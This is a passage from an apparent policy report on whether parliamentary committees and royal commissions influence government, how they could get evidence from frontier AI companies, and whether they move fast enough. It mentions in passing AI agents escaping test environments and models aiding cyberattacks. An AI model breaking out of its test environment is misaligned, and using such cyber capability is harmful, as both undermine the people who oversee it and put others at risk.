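Russell and Benton's 40% acceptance rate covers the recommendations that the seven committees they studied made to central government between 1997 and 2010. They classified each recommendation by the action it called for, compared it with the government's reply and looked for evidence that the government had later carried it out. *An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament*, a later study that borrows their method, reports that the government implemented about 44% of the recommendations whose progress Russell and Benton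 could measure.

Implementation can exceed acceptance because the two percentages have different denominators. Governments also sometimes reject a proposal and then adopt it.

According to the Nuffield Foundation, about 40% of the recommendations asked for a small change or for existing policy to continue. About a third of those that called for significant change succeeded. Only about a fifth of all recommendations concerned flagship policies.

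The later study shows more clearly what happens as committees ask for more. It covers 20 inquiries between 2005 and 2017 in which committees of either House reviewed how an existing Act was working. The researchers split the reports into 504 separate requests. The government accepted 39% of them in full or in part, rejected 36% in full or in part, and gave no answer at all to 10%. The acceptance rate fell at every step up in difficulty:

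| What the committee asked for | Accepted in full or in part |
|---|---|
| Support for existing policy or law, with no new action | 64% |
| Publishing information, issuing guidance or holding a review | 53% |
| Changing a practice, running a pilot, or providing money or training | 44% |
| Changing a policy or regulations, or making minor amendments to an Act | 27% |
| Substantially amending an Act, repealing clauses, or legislating in some unspecified form | 17% |
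| Passing a new law, or repealing all or part of an Act | 0% |

The last row covers only seven requests, and the government rejected six of them. Committees rarely ask for that much, and 41% of all requests needed little or no action.

Committee clerks offered two explanations. They said that most of the Acts were working as intended but officials had applied them badly, and that members settled for weaker wording so that everyone could sign. All 20 reports were unanimous. Tama's evidence suggests that unanimity makes a report more influential, but committees may be asking for less to achieve it.

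### The 444 Australian recommendations

In *A return to the classics* (2022), Stark, Punter and Zarrabi tracked 444 recommendations from six federal inquiries that reported between 2002 and 2015. They chose an early cut-off to give governments time to act. For each recommendation, they compared the government's response with documents and, if necessary, asked the responsible agency what it had done. They also interviewed 48 people about the results. Most were outsiders, because the researchers thought public servants might exaggerate the government's success.

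| Subject of the inquiry | Recommendations | Implemented at least in part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the insurer HIH | 61 | 36 | 59% |
| Building and construction industry | 212 | 80 | 38% |
| Australian companies and the UN Oil-for-Food Programme | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Outbreak of horse flu | 38 | 38 | 100% |
| Home insulation scheme in which workers died | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Trade union governance and corruption | 79 | 30 | 38% |
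| Total | 444 | 201 | 45% |

Governments had fully implemented 166 of the 444 recommendations and partly implemented another 35. The implementation rate is 45% (201 of 444) if partial reforms count and 37% (166 of 444) if they do not, so the coding rule alone changes the result by eight percentage points.

Other reasonable choices also change the rate. The two inquiries into construction and trade unions produced 291 of the recommendations, about two-thirds, so the 45% mostly reflects how governments handled advice on industrial relations. Averaging the six inquiries' separate rates gives 60%, because the five recommendations on the Oil-for-Food Programme then count as much as the 212 on construction. The horse flu inquiry, which was not legally a royal commission either, was added by the researchers to replace one that had made no recommendations. Without it, the pooled rate is 40%.

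The largest difference between counts comes from whether researchers accept government replies as proof of implementation. The government replied to 142 of the construction recommendations by saying that a bill it was preparing reflected its response. Stark and colleagues found that only 43 of them made it into the revised legislation. A researcher who relied on the replies could have counted up to 99 more recommendations as implemented, raising the overall rate to as much as 68%.

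The problem is even clearer with the home insulation commission. Its report had no numbered list, so the researchers had to identify its 49 recommendations from the text. The government's response listed six "action points" and described them as complete or nearly so. One of the six, compensation for the families of the dead workers, was not something the commission had recommended. The researchers found that the government had carried out about a quarter of the 49 recommendations.

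Governments also passed recommendations to other bodies and marked them as implemented without checking. After the HIH inquiry, the federal government handed 29 of the 61 recommendations to regulators, private organisations and the states. The prudential regulator, which supervises banks and insurers, implemented most of those it received. The states, the stock exchange and the bodies responsible for accounting standards neglected theirs.

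Stark and colleagues conclude that governments have not extensively implemented the recommendations of this century's royal commissions. Their sample supports this conclusion, but it ends before the commissions on child sexual abuse, banking and aged care. Parliament passed major legislation after the banking and aged care inquiries, so a count that included them might show a higher rate of implementation.

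### The 288 recommendations on child protection

A review of a larger group of inquiries found a higher implementation rate. The royal commission on child sexual abuse commissioned the Parenting Research Centre's *Implementation of recommendations arising from previous inquiries* (2015), which rated 288 recommendations from 67 inquiries, including parliamentary committees, law reform commissions and ombudsmen as well as royal commissions. The centre concluded that governments had implemented 48% in full and 16% in part and had not implemented 21%. It could not determine what had happened to the other 14%.

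Senior staff at the royal commission chose these recommendations because they considered them important, and the researchers never got a detailed explanation of the choices. The sample therefore cannot be treated as representative of Australian inquiries. The researchers also relied on documents the governments supplied. Lawyers checked whether legislation matched the recommendations that called for it, but the researchers did not have time to ask regulators or charities whether services had changed.

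The counts also depended on how the researchers classified unfinished work. In a draft, they put recommendations that governments were still considering in the "undetermined" group. They moved these to "not implemented" after the royal commission commented. Governments were still considering or working on 39% of the recommendations in the "not implemented" group, or about 8% of the whole sample. In *Royal Commission releases implementation report*, which announced the findings, the commission's chief executive, Philip Reed, opened with the combined figure of 64%, though he could equally have said that governments had verifiably finished fewer than half.

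Governments were more likely to have fully implemented recommendations from older inquiries, and they often said they were still working on newer ones. Recommendations about legislation were the most likely to be only partly implemented or not implemented at all.

Aged care shows how far a single set of facts can stretch. Pearls and Irritations quotes the Inspector-General's tally from May 2025, four years after the royal commission reported. Its categories cover 130 of the 148 recommendations:

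- finalised: 13
- substantially progressed: 54
- started but only partly progressed: 53
- not started: 10, including 7 that the government had not accepted

On these numbers, the government had finished 10% of the recommendations, finished or made substantial progress on 52%, and at least started 92%. All three figures are accurate, but a minister and a campaigner would probably quote different ones.

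American studies don't offer a comparable rate, because they mostly count commissions rather than recommendations. Wolanin found that the executive or Congress acted on an important recommendation from about half of 99 commissions, which is a much lower bar for each commission. The Australian construction inquiry met it because it led to a new regulator for the building industry, even though the government did not carry out 62% of its recommendations.

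### Aboriginal deaths in custody

The most serious Australian dispute about a count concerns the Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths in Custody. It investigated 99 deaths in prisons and police cells between 1980 and 1989, and made 339 recommendations in 1991. The commissioners found that Aboriginal people in custody did not die at a higher rate than others in custody, and that so many had died because the authorities locked up so many. Many of the recommendations therefore aimed to keep Aboriginal people out of prison, and others aimed to make custody safer.

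In a 2018 review for the federal government, Deloitte Access Economics concluded that governments had fully implemented 64% of the recommendations, mostly implemented another 14%, and not implemented 6%.

In a joint response published that year, a group of academics and other specialists objected that the review relied on governments' accounts of their own work, and that it checked whether governments had taken some relevant action but not whether the action had worked. They feared that the high score would mislead policymakers.

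The figures on imprisonment support them. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up about one in seven Australian prisoners in 1991 and more than one in four in 2018, although they were only about 3% of the population. Deloitte judged that governments had adopted most of the commission's advice, but this overrepresentation, which the commissioners considered the fundamental problem, got much worse.

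A count of this kind gives every recommendation equal weight, so a proposal to make prison a last resort counts the same as one about keeping better records. A parliament can also satisfy the prison proposal by writing the principle into a sentencing law, then pass stricter bail laws that send more people to jail.

But the commission had some success. The Australian Institute of Criminology found in 2019 that Indigenous prisoners had become less likely to die in prison than other prisoners, and that their rate of death by hanging had fallen. The commission had urged prisons to remove fixtures that people could use to hang themselves, which probably helped. Governments found it easier to make cells safer than to imprison fewer people, and a single percentage for all 339 recommendations does not show that difference.

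### Why the rate does not measure influence

In the British figures, an inquiry's score depends heavily on what it asks for. Judging by the acceptance rates in the table, a committee that asked only for reviews and guidance could expect to have about half its recommendations accepted, compared with about one in six for a committee that asked only for substantial changes to an Act. That difference would not be evidence that either committee was more persuasive.

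Inquiries with the same implementation rate can differ in their effects. Governments implemented 38% of the recommendations from each of two Australian inquiries, the construction commission and the trade union commission. People who knew the construction industry agreed that its commission had led to important changes, above all the new regulator, but nobody Stark and colleagues interviewed would say that the trade union commission had led to significant outcomes. The Oil-for-Food inquiry made only five recommendations, and all were implemented, but the two laws that followed had little effect on policy.

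An inquiry also gets credit for whatever the government already intended to do. Suppose a committee makes ten recommendations, and the government carries out only the eight that a department had already planned. The committee has an implementation rate of 80% without having changed policy. A committee that gets ministers to adopt three of ten recommendations they opposed has a rate of only 30%, although it has had more influence on policy.

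A count made too early misses reforms that arrive late, as the older child protection inquiries suggest, and a single count misses later reversals. The construction regulator that came out of the 2003 inquiry lasted until 2012. A later government restored it in 2016, and another abolished it in 2023. In 2010 or 2018, an analyst would have counted that recommendation as carried out, but not in 2014 or 2024.

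The hardest problem is that nobody can observe what the government would have done without the inquiry. An inquiry's effect is the chance that a government adopts a proposal after the inquiry recommends it, minus the chance that it would have adopted the proposal anyway. The counts above estimate only the first chance. With a 45% implementation rate, the inquiries added ten percentage points if governments would have adopted 35% of the proposals anyway, and forty points if they would have adopted only 5%.

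The counts also can't measure most kinds of influence beyond recommendations, such as a bank searching its files because a competitor has been embarrassed. So the rates are bad evidence for both sceptics and enthusiasts. A government that ignores 55% of an inquiry's advice may still have changed course because of the rest.

### What the rates imply for a demanding AI recommendation

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called in November 2026 for a regulator of frontier AI. If that requires a new statute, it belongs in the bottom row of the British table, where the government accepted none of seven requests. Seven cases are too few to show that the chance is zero, because a government that accepted a third of such requests in the long run would still accept none of seven about 6% of the time. Russell and Benton found that about a third of calls for significant change succeed,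 but that rate is probably too high for a new regulator, because "significant" covers many much smaller changes.

Roughly 10% to 20% seems a reasonable starting estimate for the chance that a government accepts a committee report's request for a new frontier AI law. The chance that the law is in force within two or three years must be lower, since ministers can accept a proposal and then fail to find time for a bill.

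Several facts about this case could raise or lower the estimate. The later British study found that governments were more likely to reject recommendations from committees with opposition chairs, and Liam Byrne, who chairs this one, belongs to the governing party. The attack on Hugging Face, four months before Byrne's committee reported, may also have made ministers more willing to act. But ministers had already left an AI bill out of their legislative programme, and they would be regulating companies that they want to invest in Britain.

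More modest AI proposals are much more likely to be accepted. Requests that AISI publish more of its test results, or that ministers review the rules on incident reporting, resemble the kinds that governments accepted about half the time. Requests for more AISI funding fall in the group with a 44% rate. A committee could raise its acceptance rate by filling its report with such requests, and some would be useful, but they would not create any power to make a developer hand over a model.

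Ministers had raised the idea of an incident reporting duty before the committee published its report, so this is one of the committee's recommendations more likely to be carried out. It is also one of the hardest to credit to the committee, so its adoption might be weak evidence of the committee's influence.

When Australian governments passed recommendations to others, bodies with no obligation to act often did not carry them out. The prudential regulator, however, had powers over insurers and mostly acted on the HIH advice. Similarly, if ministers accept a recommendation and then ask AI companies to carry it out voluntarily, it may be counted as accepted while the companies' behaviour stays the same.

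### A study that could show cause

Researchers could estimate what inquiries add by comparing similar subjects that did and did not get one. The House of Lords is a possible setting, because its members propose subjects for special inquiry committees each year and the House takes up only a few. Before the choices were known, researchers could list the reforms that experts and campaigners were already proposing on every shortlisted subject. They could then track those reforms for ten years to see whether governments adopted more of them on the subjects that got an inquiry.

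Researchers need to list the reforms in advance because subjects without an inquiry would have no recommendations to track. People who did not know which subjects had won an inquiry should also rate how demanding each reform was and whether ministers already supported it. Otherwise, the researchers could be comparing easy reforms with hard ones.

The comparison would still be imperfect if the House tended to choose subjects on which the government was ready to act. Choosing at random among the finalists would solve that, and little would be lost, because the House already turns down worthwhile subjects. The same method would work for reviews of existing Acts. *An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament* counts seventy Acts from the 2010 to 2013 sessions that were due for review, and committees had examined two of them. Parliament could choose the next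 few at random and see whether governments amended them more often than the rest.

Researchers would need about 135 reforms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 35% adoption rate and a 20% one at the usual 5% significance level. In practice they would need more, because reforms on one subject tend to succeed or fail together, but the number is still manageable.

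A lottery could not determine the value of commissions that follow disasters, because there are too few of them and nobody would assign them at random. It would also measure only how much an inquiry helps existing ideas, and would miss any new ones the inquiry came up with. That may be acceptable for frontier AI, since proposals for testing, incident reporting and access to models are already circulating. The more serious drawback is that the results would take about ten years.

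## Whether inquiries can get the evidence from AI companies

An inquiry into frontier AI needs facts that mostly only the developers have, such as how often their agents have got out of a test environment, what their unreleased models can do and which staff warnings their managers overruled. Companies publish some of this, but an inquiry that relies on what they publish will probably miss the problems they least want to discuss.

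### How much a summons is worth

Dominic Cummings, who ran the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 Brexit referendum, showed how little a British select committee can do to someone who doesn't mind bad publicity. In 2018 the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee wanted to question him about the campaign's use of data. He refused an invitation, then a summons, then an order from the House of Commons. In March 2019 the Committee of Privileges found him in contempt of Parliament, and on 2 April the House passed a resolution admonishing him. He suffered no other penalty. That July the new prime minister, Boris Johnson, made him one of his most senior advisers.

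Most people care enough about their reputations to attend when a committee summons them. Rupert Murdoch at first refused to attend a hearing on phone hacking in July 2011, and his son James offered a later date, but both came on the day the committee wanted after it summoned them. AI companies also have something to lose in Britain, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed cooperation agreements with the government since early 2025, so they are likely to attend when a committee asks. They may be less willing to hand over documents, which is much harder than sending someone to a hearing.

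In 2022 the Committee of Privileges proposed making it a criminal offence to ignore a summons without a reasonable excuse. That would bring select committees closer to American practice. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, spent four months in prison in 2024 for defying a subpoena from the House committee on the January 6 attack. But even there, the executive decides whether to prosecute, and the Justice Department declined to charge Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, who had handed over some documents and then stopped cooperating.

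The 9/11 Commission could issue a subpoena if its chairman and vice chairman agreed, or if six of its ten members voted for one. It issued three in the autumn of 2003, to the Federal Aviation Administration, the Defense Department and New York City. Staff had discovered that the aviation agency was withholding tapes and records. The recordings contradicted air defence officials, who had told the commission in May that the military was ready to intercept United Airlines Flight 93. Controllers at the air defence centre responsible did not hear about the hijacking until the plane had crashed.

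The commission never subpoenaed the White House. It settled for a deal that let a few of its people read the president's daily intelligence briefings and take notes, which the White House reviewed. The threat of a subpoena probably helped it get this access.

Hayne's banking royal commission shows what compulsory access to documents can add. AMP had given ASIC a report by the law firm Clayton Utz on AMP's fees for no service and presented it as independent. The commission obtained the report's 25 drafts, which included changes that people at AMP had requested. A voluntary hearing probably would not have produced them. AI developers also publish safety assessments of their models, and an inquiry that could compel the drafts would learn which findings were removed before publication.

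The power to compel evidence does not help an inquiry that cannot read what it receives. In 2010 Goldman Sachs answered a document request from the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission with about 2.5 billion pages, and the commission then had to subpoena the bank to get usable answers.

### The Facebook inquiry of 2017–19

The Commons inquiry into disinformation is the best-documented attempt by a British committee to get evidence from a foreign technology company. It began in January 2017, stopped for the June election, and restarted that September under the same chair, the Conservative MP Damian Collins. It heard 73 witnesses at 23 hearings.

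Facebook's voluntary evidence turned out to be unreliable. In February 2018 the committee travelled to Washington to question technology companies. Simon Milner, a Facebook policy director, said that any data the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held would not be Facebook user data. But Facebook had known since December 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to the consultancy. Five weeks after the hearing, newspapers published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, and he testified to the committee later that month.

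The committee then asked Mark Zuckerberg to testify. Facebook sent its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, and the MPs found his answers inadequate. A committee can't summon someone who is abroad, so Collins threatened to summon Zuckerberg the next time he entered the UK. Zuckerberg testified to the US Congress in April and met leaders of the European Parliament in May, but never appeared before the committee. In November the committee held a joint session with legislators from eight other countries. Facebook sent a policy executive, Richard Allan, who sat beside an empty chair with Zuckerberg's name in front of it.

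The committee got its best evidence by luck. Ted Kramer, founder of the small American software company Six4Three, was in London on business that same month. His company was suing Facebook in California for cutting off its access to users' data. Through the lawsuit it had obtained internal Facebook emails, which the court had ordered it to keep secret. The committee ordered Kramer to hand them over. Parliament's Serjeant at Arms went to his hotel with a final warning, and when he missed the two-hour deadline, officials escorted him to Parliament and told him he risked a fine or prison. The Commons had not fined anyone since 1666, but the threat apparently persuaded Kramer to give up the documents.

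The committee published about 250 pages in December, and parliamentary privilege protected it from legal action in Britain. The emails showed that Facebook had let some companies, including Netflix and Airbnb, keep special access to data after it restricted most developers. In one exchange from 2013, a manager proposed cutting off Vine, a rival video app owned by Twitter, and Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." Facebook said that Six4Three had picked documents that gave a misleading picture.

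This episode is an encouraging sign of what internal documents can reveal, but a poor model for obtaining them. It depended on a lawsuit that had already extracted the emails and on an American with a copy happening to visit London. Kramer also took the legal risk himself, and the California judge called what had happened unconscionable.

### What reached the Online Safety Act

The committee's final report, in February 2019, called for a compulsory code of ethics for technology companies, an independent regulator to enforce it and a levy on the industry to pay for the regulator. The Online Safety Act of October 2023 has provisions similar to all three. Companies have legal duties to protect users, the communications regulator Ofcom enforces those duties, and larger companies pay fees to cover the cost.

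The committee deserves only part of the credit. In May 2018, two months before its interim report, ministers promised a white paper on online harms. Children's charities campaigned for the law for years, and the academic Lorna Woods and the former official William Perrin developed its central idea, a duty of care. The Act also leaves out much of what the inquiry covered. It created an offence of knowingly sending false messages to cause harm, but platforms have no general duty to deal with legal misinformation aimed at adults.

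The Act gives Ofcom enforcement powers that the committee lacked. Ofcom can demand information from companies, including foreign ones, and fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue for breaking the rules. It can also make a company name a senior manager, who may face prosecution if the company fails to supply the information. The inquiry had made the need for these powers obvious, but there's no proof that ministers wrote them into the Act because of the empty chair.

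A related change came much sooner. Elizabeth Denham, the information commissioner, who enforced data protection law, told the committee that her powers were too weak. In March 2018 she needed several days to get a warrant to search Cambridge Analytica's offices. Ministers gave her stronger powers in the Data Protection Act that May. This looks like a better example of influence, because a bill was already going through Parliament and the scandal had just shown why the change mattered.

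### The hearing of 13 October 2026

The business committee was gentler with AI companies. On 22 September it published letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence three weeks later. All four sent representatives, so the committee did not need to test whether a summons would work.

The committee scheduled four former insiders first, then the companies, then officials, with an hour each for the first two panels. Its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the first panel as Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both worked at OpenAI; the AI researcher Aengus Lynch; and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist.

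Kokotajlo said that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high", as Koopman (2026) reported in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. He had left OpenAI because he no longer believed it would act responsibly. He also said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements, and that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous".

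The claim about suppressed research is the most useful of these because MPs could check it by asking OpenAI which papers it held back, who decided and why. The judgement about risk tolerance matters too, but it is an opinion Kokotajlo had already expressed in public. Adler had likewise told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI companies don't know how to control what they are creating, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

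Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 and acknowledged that its culture might have changed since. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, could have described much more recent events. *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning called to UK* (Koopman, 2026) reported that Coxon had received an invitation, but the committee did not list him among the day's witnesses.

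The MPs put the insiders' evidence to the companies' panel straight afterwards, which was a good idea because the companies had no time to prepare a joint line. But the companies had sent Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, Rob Sherman of Meta and Owen Larter of Google DeepMind. The first three run policy teams, and the committee listed none of the four as a researcher or engineer. The four companies shared an hour, so each had about 15 minutes, including questions.

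The committee was also unlikely to learn many new facts from the questions it had planned. The sample questions in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) included whether safety testing should be mandatory before release, whether firms accepted compulsory incident reporting, and what would prevent a race to the bottom. A company can fully answer policy questions like these without revealing anything about its models.

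The companies' answers seem to have been unsurprising. Byrne, the chair, described "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe" in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This was worth having on the record because companies that disagree cannot credibly claim that the industry has settled on good rules of its own. But Byrne did not point to any incident or test result that a company had disclosed for the first time.

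The most newsworthy admission came from the last panel, which consisted of Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, and two senior civil servants, Cat Little of the Cabinet Office and Alexandra Jones of the business department. By Byrne's account, senior officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act, though the Cabinet Office had announced only the day before that it would look at incident reporting.

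A hearing like this could get more out of the same witnesses. AISI and the companies appeared on the same afternoon, so MPs could have asked each side how many days AISI had with each company's latest model before release, and whether the company had refused any of AISI's requests. Neither answer would reveal a trade secret, and any discrepancy between the two sides' answers would be worth pursuing.

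Committees can also get factual answers in writing. The Treasury Committee (2025) published written responses from AI providers in October 2025. Lawyers usually check such letters, which makes them dull, but a company can't later claim that its witness misspoke. A sensible committee would send the factual questions first and use the hearing to ask about gaps in the answers. The business committee could do this, because it plans to keep its inquiry open, return to unanswered questions and test companies' accounts against independent evidence.

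### Companies based abroad

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged in November that most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so a committee could summon some of their employees. But the people who decide whether to release a model, and the records of those decisions, are mostly in California.

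An AI company's home government can also obstruct access to evidence. At a July hearing recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Byrne said that the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models. Until British officials have seen a model, they cannot tell Parliament much about it.

An Australian royal commission would have the same difficulty, despite its much stronger powers at home. Hayne could threaten AMP's executives with prosecution because they lived and worked in Australia. An American commission with subpoena power could reach OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which is a strong reason to prefer an American inquiry into a particular failure at one of them. But it would be no better placed than a British committee to question a Chinese developer.

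### Protecting witnesses

Insiders have supplied much of the best evidence, so it matters how companies treat them. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company's exit terms said that departing staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. He refused to sign, although he believed the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. Most people would have signed, and an inquiry would not have heard from them.

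British law has long protected committee witnesses on paper. In 1891 a Welsh stationmaster, John Hood, gave evidence to a select committee about railway workers' hours, and Cambrian Railways dismissed him. Parliament responded with the Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892, which makes it a crime to punish someone for evidence given in good faith to a select committee or a royal commission. Parliamentary privilege also prevents a company from suing a witness in a British court over testimony, even if the witness signed a confidentiality agreement.

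Neither protection does much for a researcher in San Francisco whose employer can cancel her shares under American law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities, but not those who report them to a foreign parliament. The business committee listed weak whistleblower protection among the ten gaps it identified, but a new British statute would mainly help people who work in Britain.

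In the meantime, ministers could ask every developer that has a cooperation agreement with the government to promise in writing not to enforce confidentiality or non-disparagement terms against anyone who gives evidence to Parliament. A refusal would itself be informative. Committees can also take evidence in private, which lowers the risk to current employees, but MPs then have to judge accusations that the company can't properly answer. Private testimony is therefore most useful for helping a committee decide which documents to request.

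### What AISI could tell Parliament

A Commons committee has a handful of permanent staff, who also cover its other subjects. They could not easily judge whether a company had tested a model properly, even if they had all the data. AISI could make that judgement. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

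However, getting AISI's help has not always been easy, even though it is a government body that reports to ministers and has no trade secrets of its own to protect. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. It described the request as central to the evidence it needed. De Zoete appeared five weeks after the letter.

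A better reason for AISI to be cautious is that it depends on companies' goodwill for access to models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). If it passed confidential results to MPs, developers might give it less access. A legal right of access would remove most of this problem. Until AISI has that right, the safest things for it to report are facts about cooperation, such as which companies refused a request for access or released a model before fixing a serious problem that AISI had found.

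Some findings would need more protection, because a detailed account of how a model helped to plan a cyberattack could help an attacker. Parliament already has a body for such material, the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses and can read classified documents. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports before they are published, which gives the government a good deal of control over publication. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, and the public did not see it until July 2020.

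Australia's Royal Commissions Act does not oblige a witness to disclose a "secret process of manufacture". An AI company might argue that its training methods qualify, and no court has settled the point. But a safety inquiry could usually do without those methods. It would have more use for test results, incident logs and internal warnings, which are much harder to describe as a manufacturing process.

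### The lawsuit over the US AI commission

An inquiry that offers secrecy to get evidence can end up hiding its own work. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. These executives knew a great deal about AI, so the commission could learn what companies knew far more easily than a select committee could. But they were also advising the government on a technology their companies wanted to sell it, and the commission met in private.

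The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence for its records and sued in September 2019. The commission argued that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to it. Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed that December, and in June 2020 he ruled that the commission also had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act. That act requires advisory bodies to open their meetings to the public and publish their papers, with exceptions for classified and commercially confidential material.

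The commission held a public meeting by video the next month and several more before it finished. It published a final report of about 750 pages in March 2021, so openness did not stop it from doing its work. The exceptions in the law are roughly what an AI inquiry would need. It could close meetings to discuss a company's test results or hear from a nervous employee, while the public could still see who was advising it and what those advisers stood to gain.

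## Whether inquiries are fast enough for frontier AI

Disputes over evidence take time, and AI companies release new models every few months, so an inquiry may end up describing models that nobody uses any more. How much that matters depends on how long the inquiry takes and how long the government then takes to act. Both varied widely across three inquiries into fast-moving subjects.

| Inquiry | Set up | Final report | Main law | Set-up to report | Report to law |
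|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnock committee on embryo research (UK) | July 1982 | 18 July 1984 | 1 November 1990 | 24 months | 75 months |
| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (US) | 20 May 2009 | 27 January 2011 | 21 July 2010 | 20 months | Law came 6 months before the report |
| Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (UK) | 16 July 2012 | 19 June 2013 | 18 December 2013 | 11 months | 6 months |

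The slowest inquiry took about twice as long to report as the quickest. The time between report and law varied far more, which suggests that politics mattered more than how fast the members worked.

### What decided the speed

#### A bill was waiting for the banking commission

In the summer of 2012, after regulators found that traders had tried to rig LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up a commission of MPs and peers under Andrew Tyrie. The motion that created it, printed in Parliament's official record (Hansard, *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, 2012), required it to report on legislation by 18 December 2012 so that ministers could use its advice in a banking bill they planned to introduce in January 2013. The motion also let the commission meet during the summer recess, have barristers question witnesses and send a single member to take evidence on a technical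 point.

The final report followed in June 2013 with more than 100 recommendations. Within three weeks, ministers accepted the main ones in HM Treasury's *The Government's response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* (2013), including new rules to hold senior managers personally responsible for misconduct in the areas they ran. The banking bill was still before Parliament, so the government added these rules by amendment, and they became law that December.

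This was quick partly because an earlier inquiry had done much of the work. According to the Institute for Government's *Bank outsourcing*, the bill came from a commission under the economist Sir John Vickers, which the government set up in June 2010 and gave just over a year to report. The law took three and a half years from the time the commission was set up.

The haste also caused problems. MPs finished their line-by-line review of the bill on 16 April 2013, according to *Hansard References*, the official list of its stages, two months before the proposals on senior managers came out. One new rule required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach, but Parliament replaced it with a milder duty in 2016, before regulators had ever used it. The rest of the regime for senior managers took effect only in March 2016.

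#### Parliament could not agree about embryos

A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a statutory authority to license fertility treatment and embryo research, and a ban on keeping a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, attributes the delay in legislating to a struggle between scientists and mostly religious opponents of the research. In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have stopped experiments on embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

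Powell's bill never became law, but ministers could see how divided Parliament was. They held a consultation in 1986 and published their plans in November 1987. They then offered MPs a choice between two draft clauses, one banning the research and one allowing it under licence.

Another part of the same report became law in about a year. Warnock's committee had opposed commercial surrogacy agencies, almost everyone agreed, and Parliament banned the agencies in 1985. The health minister Tony Newton later said this consensus had let the government act quickly (Hansard, 1988). Both laws came from the same report, so the committee's pace cannot explain why one took one year and the other six.

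The delay also changed the result. The vote on Powell's bill suggests that Parliament would have banned embryo research if it had settled the question in early 1985. By 1990 scientists had organised and won over many politicians, and the law allowed the research. This should worry people who want strict rules for AI, because a long wait gives an industry time to make its case too.

#### Congress did not wait for its commission

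Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009, but party leaders did not appoint its ten members until mid-July. The commission had a mandate of 22 topics and a deadline of 15 December 2010. The House passed its version of the financial reform bill in December 2009 and the Senate passed its own in May 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2010). President Obama signed the final text in July, five months before the commission's deadline.

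At a hearing after the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission released its report, the Republican Steve Stivers complained that only Congress would "recognize a problem, pass a solution, and then study the problem" (House Committee on Financial Services, *The Final Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, 2011). The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, argues that Congress missed the root causes of the financial crisis because it had not seen the commission's findings.

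Waiting probably would not have helped much. The commissioners split, producing a majority report and two dissents that disagreed about the causes. Phil Angelides (2011), in *Testimony before the House Committee on Financial Services*, said that the Act directly addressed the problems his majority had identified. As chairman he was hardly neutral, but at the same hearing the Democrat Barney Frank quoted a dissenting commissioner, Peter Wallison, who had complained that the majority's analysis supported the law.

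In 2009, Congress already had a bill and a financial crisis. It did not have both in 2004, when it enacted a version of the 9/11 Commission's plan five months after the commission's report. Congress again has bills on AI, but it is under less pressure than in 2009.

### How much AI changes during an inquiry

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyberattack tasks that models can complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Task length is the time AISI staff estimate a human expert would need, for example to find and exploit a weakness in a program.

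If the trend continues, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/5) over *t* months:

- During a six-month inquiry it grows about 2.3-fold, since 2^(6/5) ≈ 2.3.
- During an eighteen-month inquiry it grows about 12-fold, since 2^(18/5) ≈ 12.

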